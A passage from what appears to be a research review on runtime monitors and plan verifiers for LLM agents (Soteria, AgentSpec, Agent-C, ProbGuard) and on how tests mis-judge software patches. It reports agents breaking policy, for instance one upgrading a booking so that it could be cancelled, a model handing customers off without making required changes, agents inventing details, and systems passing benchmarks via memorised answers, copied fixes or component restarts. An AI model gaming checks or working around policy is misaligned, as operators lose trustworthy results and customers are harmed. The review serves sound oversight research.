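A plan verifier can reject the plan at the start if any path to a successful end omits the email. *Soteria* does this, and it checks again for missing steps when the task ends. Even then, the email goes out only if the agent follows the plan.

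The experiments with *Soteria* provide little evidence about rules that require the agent to take a later step. Only two of the 98 rules that its developers wrote for three benchmarks are of this kind. Both require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it.

### How Soteria verifies and monitors a plan

Before any tasks begin, a language model drafts formal rules from the written policy and the tool descriptions, and people check the rules against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark. Each tool also has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result.

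A *Soteria* plan is a diagram of states and transitions without loops. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and it can have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far. The faulty plan for RES123 has four steps:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since the booking.
3. If the answer is at most 24, go to step 4. Otherwise refuse the request and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation.

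Let Σ(*s*) be everything that the verifier knows about the plan's data at state *s*. It then tries to prove three kinds of condition:

- Every call meets its tool's precondition. For a call to tool *a* with inputs *v* and guard *g*, this means Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ(*v*).
- The plan can't get stuck. Σ(*s*) must be satisfiable, so that the state is reachable, and Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ, so that at least one guard is always true. The guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case.
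- Every path obeys the policy. The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path and tests the rules at the end. For every cancellation in the log, there must be an earlier flown check on the same reservation, with the result that no flight has been flown.

The plan for RES123 meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The language model receives the broken rule and revises the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiments. If no version passes, *Soteria* uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

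Common procedures such as cancellations and refunds have their own sub-plans. *Soteria* verifies each sub-plan separately and then treats it as a single tool with a contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote each plan in one piece.

While the agent works, a monitor adds each proposed call to the record and tests the rules on the result. The inputs are now known, so the test is quick and needs no solver. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. The agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule, for example to look up a second reservation that the customer mentions. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan.

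### Results on 207 tasks

The developers tested *Soteria* with four language models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures involving files and other software. Conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, was 100% with *Soteria* for every model on every benchmark, and at most 93% with the four alternatives they tested.

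The table gives safe success rates. The figures in brackets also include tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule. With *Soteria*, there were no such tasks.

| Model | Airline, no checker | Airline, *Soteria* | Retail, no checker | Retail, *Soteria* | Toolathlon, no checker | Toolathlon, *Soteria* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% (48.0%) | 60.0% | 20.2% (27.2%) | 35.1% | 2.3% (11.6%) | 11.6% |
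| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% (52.0%) | 62.0% | 34.2% (37.7%) | 45.6% | 2.3% (14.0%) | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% (58.0%) | 70.0% | 31.6% (38.6%) | 56.1% | 4.7% (16.3%) | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% (64.0%) | 88.0% | 46.5% (53.5%) | 90.4% | 11.6% (30.2%) | 18.6% |

Part of the gain came from having a plan that named the change to make, and had little to do with blocking. Without a checker, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information for a retail request and then handed the customer over to a person. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. With such a plan, it always made the change.

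On Toolathlon, some models completed fewer tasks with *Soteria*. Without a checker, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without breaking a rule. With *Soteria*, it completed eight. Haiku's total fell from seven to four. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. The most common violation on Toolathlon was writing a file without first looking at the folder or reading the file back afterwards, which is careless but often harmless.

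The perfect conformance scores show that the monitor works, but not that its rules capture the airline's policy, because the developers measured conformance with the same rules that the monitor enforces. While auditing the results, they corrected some incorrect rules and added missing ones, so a new set of rules would probably have more gaps. In one run without a checker, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which the policy doesn't permit. The monitor would have required the flown check, but none of the 24 airline rules appears to forbid the upgrade.

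The developers also added *Soteria*'s parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

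Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model, since the agent could still ignore a verified plan. The monitor removed all the rest. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, but more than a third of its completions without the monitor involved a violation. So the monitor seems to have redirected the agent to a safe route instead of stopping it. The developers did not test the monitor without a plan, so these results don't show how much the plan helped redirect the agent.

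The main results come from a single run per task. A repeat with GPT-5.4-mini used five runs and fewer planning retries. In it, *Soteria* averaged a safe success rate of 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for a monitor with the same rules in AgentSpec's format. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference in violations was clearer, with zero per run for *Soteria* and 4.4 for the monitor.

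*Soteria* makes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from 32 to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, *Soteria* reduced the cost from 97 to 43 cents.

### AgentSpec: rules with a chosen response

Each AgentSpec rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. One rule applies when an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the agent must ask the user first. Other possible responses are stopping, running a predefined action, or having the language model reconsider.

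Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents in three settings. In the first, a programming agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program in 422 cases. In two categories, the programs did not contain the requested flaw. In the others, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

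The second agent was a simulated household robot. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category of hazards, including instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Stopping is a reasonable response to a hazardous instruction because there is no safe way to carry it out.

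A self-driving car usually needs a different response. For example, one rule changed the car's settings to keep a greater distance when another vehicle came within ten metres. With such rules, the car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey.

The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle an unfamiliar hazard. They also had OpenAI's o1 language model write rules from a few examples. For the household robot, 95.56% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. For the car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

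### Agent-C: generating a permitted call

Agent-C works with rules about order, such as "before cancelling a reservation, the agent must have checked that the same reservation has not been flown". It can also look up facts that don't appear in earlier calls, such as who owns an order. For models whose internal probabilities are accessible, it works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its inputs, one at a time. Agent-C checks that each input has the right type.
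2. Agent-C adds the finished call to the record and asks a logic solver whether the rules still hold.
3. If they do, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C returns to the point before the tool's name, and the model writes a different call.
4. If the model produces no permitted call within a fixed number of attempts, it receives an error message and no tool runs.

Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities Agent-C needs, so with their models it has to discard the whole call and prompt the model again, which takes more computation.

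Kamath and colleagues report that, with their checker Agent-C, every model reached 100% conformance to the policy on airline and retail tasks. Without a checker, conformance was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in line with the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, gained more: its share on the retail tasks was 25.52% without a checker, 37.39% with AgentSpec and 53.31% with Agent-C.

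Sometimes the permitted alternative is to hand the case to a person. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to an account other than the one used to pay. Without a checker, Sonnet tried to process the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, Sonnet refused and passed the customer to a human agent.

### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

All these rules take effect only when the agent is about to do something forbidden, which can be too late for a car already close to an obstacle. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk earlier.

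ProbGuard describes each situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one situation led to another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so ProbGuard estimates the probability of that transition at 16.85%. It can also assign a small probability to transitions that are possible but absent from the recordings. ProbGuard uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe situation, and intervenes if the result is below the operator's minimum, for example 0.86 when the minimum is 0.9.

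In household tasks, adding a warning to the language model's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the robot still completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. A stricter intervention that halted the robot reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed fewer tasks than with the warning.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on seven driving scenarios. At the lowest of three thresholds, it warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance, and the shortest of these warnings came too late to be useful. At the highest threshold, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but stricter thresholds can raise false alarms. The researchers learned each driving model from only 30 recorded runs, far fewer than their method needs for a formal guarantee. Even with enough data, a high estimated probability of safety doesn't rule out a violation, so ProbGuard can supplement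 a monitor that blocks forbidden calls but can't replace it.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The team ran 2,970 attempts at airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the checked versions, each model planned, acted and judged its own tool calls. After a rejection, the model received a criticism and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposed call went ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 attempts.

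The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant calls, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The table compares agents that had no checker to agents whose checker had the full policy.

| Model and tasks | No checker: completed | No checker: completed safely | Checker: completed | Checker: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
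| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate was already close to zero without a checker, and adding one did little to raise it. The checked agents also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the unchecked ones. Sah and colleagues call this extra computation the verifier tax.

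Most violations occurred because the agents made up details instead of getting them from the customer or a tool. A checker that only reads text can't reliably tell where a detail came from. In the retail tasks, the researchers' audit found made-up details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts. The interception rate of 94% therefore can't cover everything the audit counted as a violation. Sah and colleagues suggest that an ordinary program should trace each detail to its source and block the call if any detail has none. Some of *Soteria*'s rules work this way, for instance by requiring that the reservation number in a cancellation match an earlier lookup.

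### Does a rejected agent need a permitted alternative?

*Soteria* and Agent-C raised the safe success rate on customer-service tasks, while the checker in Sah and colleagues' verifier-tax study barely changed it. This may be because the systems handle rejections differently. *Soteria* shows the agent the remaining steps of a plan, and Agent-C lets the model keep trying until it writes a permitted call or runs out of attempts. In the verifier-tax study, the agent received a criticism and had to work out a safe way to continue on its own, which it failed to do in nearly 85% of cases. Sah and colleagues recommend that checkers supply recovery steps.

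Some other results support this explanation. With *Soteria*'s monitor, Gemini completed as many airline tasks as without it, and completed all of them safely. Qwen3-32B did better on the retail tasks with Agent-C than with AgentSpec's rules. ProbGuard's warnings allowed more household tasks to be completed than halting did, but also allowed more unsafe behaviour.

But the studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. The verifier-tax study used weaker agents, and its checker was a language model instead of a program. Its agents completed 21.3% of tasks when there was no rejection or tool error, and 18.7% when there were rejections but no tool errors. Most of their failures therefore can't be due to a lack of guidance after a rejection. The checker also sometimes named the missing step. In one airline task, it told the agent to verify the customer's identity, and the agent did so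 and completed the task safely.

In *Soteria*'s repeated test, AgentSpec's rules gave nearly the same safe success rate without a verified plan, which is also evidence against a large effect, at least for GPT-5.4-mini. When Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on planning puzzles, detailed feedback helped on some problems and made no difference on others.

A direct test would keep the agent, the rules and the checker the same and vary only what the checker returns when it rejects a call: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, or a refusal with a permitted next call. None of these studies made that comparison. Suggesting a permitted call seems likely to help agents that are capable enough to use it, but unlikely to be enough for an agent that rarely completes a task safely.

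### How certain the evidence is

In their review, Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims about specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They used GRADE, a system from medical research with four levels of certainty. They rated the evidence for seven claims "very low", the lowest level, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of those seven claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

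The reviewers also rated each of the 38 studies for risk of bias. Six had a low risk, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high risk, and the other six contained no claims that could be rated. AgentSpec and the verifier-tax study both had a moderate risk. A single person selected the studies, which weakens the review, though three of the reviewers later repeated the screening of one search and largely agreed.

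Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also warn that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from one study and needs independent replication.

These grades matter mainly for the completion rates. A monitor that checks every call can block forbidden ones whatever the model outputs. But how many tasks the agent still completes depends on the model, the tools and the rules, so an operator would need to measure it again for each new system.

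## Experiments and audits on software repairs checked by tests

An agent's refund takes effect as soon as the call goes through, but a developer can try out a software repair on a copy of the program before anyone depends on it. The usual check of a proposed change, called a patch, has four steps:

1. Reproduce the fault with a test that fails on the current program.
2. Apply the patch to a copy of the program.
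3. Run the failing test again and confirm that it now passes.
4. Run the tests that passed before, to see whether the patch has broken anything else.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for language models that repair software, automates this check. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each pairs a bug report or request with the change that developers made to resolve it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the report or request and the old code, but not the tests. Let *F* be the tests that fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, and *R* the tests that pass both before and after it. The benchmark accepts a patch if and only if the patched program passes every test in *F* ∪ *R*.

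The first step is easy in a benchmark because the developers wrote the tests along with their fix. For a new bug, neither exists yet. If an agent writes both the test and the patch, it may misunderstand the bug the same way in both, and the incorrect patch will pass the test.

Earlier benchmarks counted an agent's test as good if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points out that such a test might still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones. It supplies 82,579 correct and incorrect patches for 619 problems so that researchers can measure both errors.

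### What each kind of check establishes

Developers can also check a patch without running it, or check a formal description of the program.

| Method | What it examines | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Those runs gave the expected results | Faults on any other input |
| Static analysis | The code, without running it | The tool found none of the error patterns it looks for, such as the use of a null pointer | Code that runs cleanly but does the wrong thing |
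| Model checking | Every state that a formal description can reach | The description satisfies the stated property | Differences between the description and the real program |
| Proof | A logical argument about all inputs | The program, as formalised, meets its specification | Mistakes in the specification or the formalisation |

Tests and static analysis don't require a formal description of what the whole program should do, which is probably why they are so common. Model checking and proof can cover every case, but someone has to write the properties first.

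### Repairing a train controller in a loop

*Automated Support For Diagnosis and Repair*, by Alrajeh and colleagues, combines a model checker with a program that learns repairs. Their example is a formal description of a train controller. It lists operations such as opening the doors and starting the train, each with preconditions and effects, much like a planner's domain model. The description must satisfy two properties: the doors are closed whenever the train is moving, and the train accelerates within three seconds of the signal changing to "go".

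1. The model checker searches every sequence of operations that the description allows. It finds one that leaves the doors open while the train is moving.
2. An engineer or a tool adds examples of correct behaviour, such as the doors opening after the train has stopped.
3. The learner looks for a change that rules out the bad sequence and still allows the good ones. It proposes a stronger precondition: the doors may open only if they are closed and the train has stopped.
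4. If the learner finds several possible changes, an engineer chooses one. The model checker then tests the new description, and the loop continues until it finds no violation.

The examples of correct behaviour prevent overcorrection. A controller that never opened the doors would satisfy the door property, but it would rule out the example in which passengers get off.

The learner proposed a second precondition, that the doors are closed and the train is not accelerating, which rules out the sequence the model checker found. However, a train moving at a steady speed isn't accelerating either, so the doors could still open on a moving train if the description includes that state. Finding this flaw would take a new search of the whole description, because replaying the original failure would not reveal it.

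In a larger case study, on the safety system of a nuclear power plant, the loop took roughly 16 minutes, with 11 rounds of about 88 seconds each. The description was still small, with 29 basic facts and five goals. When the loop ends, the description is guaranteed to satisfy its properties, but engineers still have to show that the real software follows the description. Alrajeh and colleagues contrast this guarantee with methods that alter a program until it passes a particular test but don't prove that the repair is correct.

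### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests. Two papers from 2015, one by Qi, Long and colleagues and the other by Smith, Barr and colleagues, showed that automatically generated patches can be plausible and still wrong. A repair program that searches for any change that passes the tests may find one that doesn't do what the developers wanted. More recent studies have found the same problem in patches written by language models for SWE-bench.

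Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three engineers to each, and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 plausible patches from three repair tools. They first found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) turned out to be wrong. Running the full set is an easy improvement, though it takes more computing time.

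The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to find errors that even the full set of tests misses. It gives a language model both the generated patch and the developers' fix, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the plausible patches.

One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy raises an error when someone tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. Because of a bug, it also raised this error for ordinary coordinates when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both changes remove the false error, so both pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The developers' version raises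 the error, but the generated version accepts the invalid point.

A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches PatchDiff had flagged. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain cases, they estimate that 11% of all plausible patches are wrong. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of this range comes from unclear requirements, not from the limited sample.

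**Stronger tests for the same problems.** *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 plausible patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

GPT-5 wrote the tests in stages. A first set of general tests caught at least one plausible patch on 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for relevant lines of code that had not yet run raised the number only to 198. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects, so how much of the code the tests run is a poor guide to how many wrong patches they will catch.

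Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Forty-seven had incorrect logic, and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. On 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests. Excluding those problems, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or about 15%. These rejections still depend on the researchers' judgement of what each request implied. One request for the web framework Django involved passing a database password through an environment variable, which has to be text. Twenty-five patches worked for text passwords but failed when the password was a number, and Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. I think this is reasonable for widely used software, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numerical passwords.

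*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives some idea of how much such judgements vary. It studies another set of repair problems, for which two families of language models label the plausible patches they consider wrong, and a counterexample must confirm each label. Two of the researchers independently judged 15 of these patches. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

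The study also turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests. To avoid making the tests too strict, it kept a test only if the developers' fix and every other patch not labelled wrong passed it. This filter helps only if the available patches include enough different correct solutions.

**Review by the people who maintain the code.** In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the tests with a more demanding standard, review by maintainers. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches from five language models released in 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a language model had written each patch.

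The maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure allows for disagreement between reviewers, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the developers' own fixes, all of which the projects had already merged.

That half includes patches that worked but didn't follow the project's style, as well as patches that didn't resolve the issue or damaged other code. The agents also couldn't respond to criticism, whereas human contributors normally can. METR's study is better evidence of how much work remains after the tests pass than of how often the tests accept a wrong patch.

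As with plans, the share of accepted patches that are wrong depends on the generator as well as the checker, so these percentages may not hold for the best current models, which are newer than the ones that wrote these patches. PatchDiff and the method from Yu and colleagues both use the developers' fix as a reference, so they are suited to auditing a benchmark but can't check the first repair of a new bug.

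### Tests that reject correct patches

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI looked for the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any flaw they reported.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

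- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asks a code-analysis tool to use type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a patch that does the same work under another name fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered something that the request didn't ask for. One request describes a missing solution in a SymPy function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three separate issues with it. A patch that does exactly what the request says fails the tests for the other two.
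- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

Unfair tests are one reason a model might keep failing a problem, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. The true number may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful rejections. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. Both this result and OpenAI's can be right. OpenAI started with problems that a strong model often failed and counted those whose tests could reject a correct patch. METR reviewed a small sample of the failures and counted the actual patches that were good enough to merge.

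Unfair tests can also favor a model that has memorized the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter with that name. A model without this information could write an equally good repair and fail the tests.

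In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public problems for closer review. Software agents investigated these problems, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken. Any broken problems that the filter missed would raise these figures.

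Besides overly strict tests and unclear requests, the July audit found tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The difference again suggests that even careful reviewers disagree about what a test should cover.

OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. However, its findings about memorised answers also cast doubt on its models' successes. Its conclusions have some outside support. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, labels the benchmark "Flawed". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro. Some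 models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the problems. Neither decision confirms OpenAI's exact percentages.

When tests serve as a runtime checker, accepting a wrong patch puts faulty code into service, while rejecting a correct one wastes an attempt. If the agent can see the failing test, a wrong rejection may also steer it towards an irrelevant detail, such as the name of a function. A person should therefore check the test as well as the patch when several different repairs fail in the same place.

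### Repairing a service while people use it

A repair to a running cloud service is harder to try out in advance, because a copy of the service may not reproduce the traffic, the data or the fault. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of language-model agents that tries repairs on the live service and undoes those that make things worse.

STRATUS measures how bad the service's state *s* is with a severity score:

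*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each attempted repair then follows the same procedure:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run up to 20 commands. No other agent may change the system in the meantime.
3. Measure the severity again. Keep the changes if the system hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, restore the recorded state.

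Each attempt ends either in a state that is no worse or back where it started. By induction, no series of attempts can end in a state worse than the original failure. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression and illustrate it with examples like these:

| Repair | Severity before | During | After the commands | Decision | Final severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Keep | 9 |
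| Install a corrected version | 15 | 22 | 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Install a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo | 15 |

The severity rises during all three repairs. The guarantee covers only the states between attempts, which are the states the other agents see. Customers use the service throughout, so they may experience a severity of 30 before the system undoes the third repair.

The rule also doesn't require improvement, since a repair that does nothing leaves the severity unchanged and passes. And because the severity is a sum, a repair can cause new problems and still pass if it fixes enough others. If all the weights are 1, a repair that clears four alerts and disables three machines lowers the severity by 1, so STRATUS would keep it.

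To undo its changes, a system needs a record of the earlier state and a way to reverse every command. STRATUS puts each change on a stack and reverses the most recent one first, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. Kubernetes and similar platforms for running cloud services make undoing easier because they store a description of how the service should be set up and continually adjust the service to match. Restoring the old description is often enough.

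STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not recognise every destructive command.

The system can't undo some effects. An email can't be unsent, and a customer whose order failed during the repair may have gone elsewhere. Restoring a database to an earlier copy would also erase any orders that arrived since then. In such cases the best available option is a compensating action, such as a correction or a refund, which doesn't restore the original state. The proof assumes that undoing restores the earlier state exactly, so it doesn't cover these cases.

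When the agent can undo a repair, the repair doesn't have to succeed under every remaining diagnosis. The agent can try a repair for the most likely fault and return to the starting point if it fails.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o. STRATUS solved nine problems with undoing and retries, three with retries but no undoing, and two with a single attempt. The sample is small and the language model is old, but the comparison is direct because the rest of the system stayed the same. The results suggest that failed repairs often left the service in a state that was harder to fix. The failures were also simulated, which is common in this field. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that support for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

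STRATUS treats a repair as complete when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components appear healthy. Like software tests, these checks can accept a repair that leaves the cause in place. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems. In eight problems, it exploited the fact that faults created by the benchmark disappear when the affected component restarts. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix a real fault caused by a wrong setting or defective hardware, because the fault would remain.

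## Audits of specifications and the dispute over whether checking is easier

A test suite that omits a case is an incomplete specification, and a similar gap can lead a flawless plan validator to approve a harmful plan. The error then lies in what the validator received: the rules, the domain model or the facts about the current state. The fuel system with valves A and B could go wrong in any of these ways:

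- A rule is missing. Opening both valves at once overheats the engine, but nobody wrote this down. The plan "open A, open B, fire" meets every precondition and produces thrust, so the validator accepts it.
- The domain model is wrong. A technician has connected valve B to the backup engine, but in the model it still feeds the main engine. The validator accepts "open B, fire main engine", and no fuel arrives.
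- A sensor gives a false reading. The fuel sensor has jammed at "fuel at the engine", so the check before "fire" passes although valve A never opened.
- The world changes after the check. The tank holds fuel at noon, when the validator accepts the plan. A leak empties it before the controller opens the valve at ten past.

A fresh check before each step could catch the leak, a second sensor could expose the jammed one, and a test on the real hardware could reveal the wrong connection. The missing rule is harder to find, because the validator can't check for overheating until someone learns that it can happen.

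Certified aircraft software has failed in similar ways. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes two incidents from 2005. Near Perth, a Boeing 777's motion-sensing unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random readings. Over Europe, an Airbus A340 lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one the system judged healthier could not transmit its commands. The backup never started because the computers did not report that both had failed. Rushby traces this incident to faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked the computers against their own low-level requirements would have found nothing wrong.

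He proposes writing safety arguments in the form

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that system *S* provably meets requirement *R* if the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold. Monitors can then test some of the assumptions during use. "At most one accelerometer is faulty" would be a poor candidate, because a faulty component is often hard to detect. For the fuel system, Rushby suggests monitoring something closer to the actual danger, such as whether the pumps have run at least once in the past hour.

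### Translating ordinary language into formal rules

Translating a request into formal notation can also introduce errors. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on this step by giving them a domain model and a task description and asking them to write the starting state and goal in PDDL. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the requested problem. The best result after extra training on such problems was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B. By this count, a planner and validator using GPT-4o's files would have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem about 70% of the time.

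Zuo and colleagues check whether a file is correct by comparing it with a reference. Two files match if renaming the objects in one gives the other. The program first adds any facts that a goal implies but doesn't state. For example, a robot that has to leave every ball in room 2 must end up with empty grippers. The comparison takes about 12 milliseconds. Because it needs a correct file as the reference, it can audit a translator but can't check the translation of a new request.

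The 24.8% probably understates how often GPT-4o understood the task. Many errors came from declaring object types that the domain didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored those declarations. The models are also from 2024, and more recent results are better, at least on an easier task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals written by video game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%. These models wrote only goals, not starting states, and the three researchers work for a company in this field. Even at 96%, a tester who wrote 20 goals would have a 56% chance of at least one wrong translation, if the errors were independent.

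*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that measures of solvability and correctness can still differ substantially for whole problems, on Planetarium and on other problem sets. Feedback from parsers, planners and a language-model critic helped, but files with numbers and timing remained difficult even when more of them ran successfully.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe ARc, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services, where most of them work. ARc checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Language models translate the policy into logical rules once, and people can correct the rules. Three language models then separately translate the claim in each answer. If their translations agree, a logic solver tests whether the claim follows from the rules.

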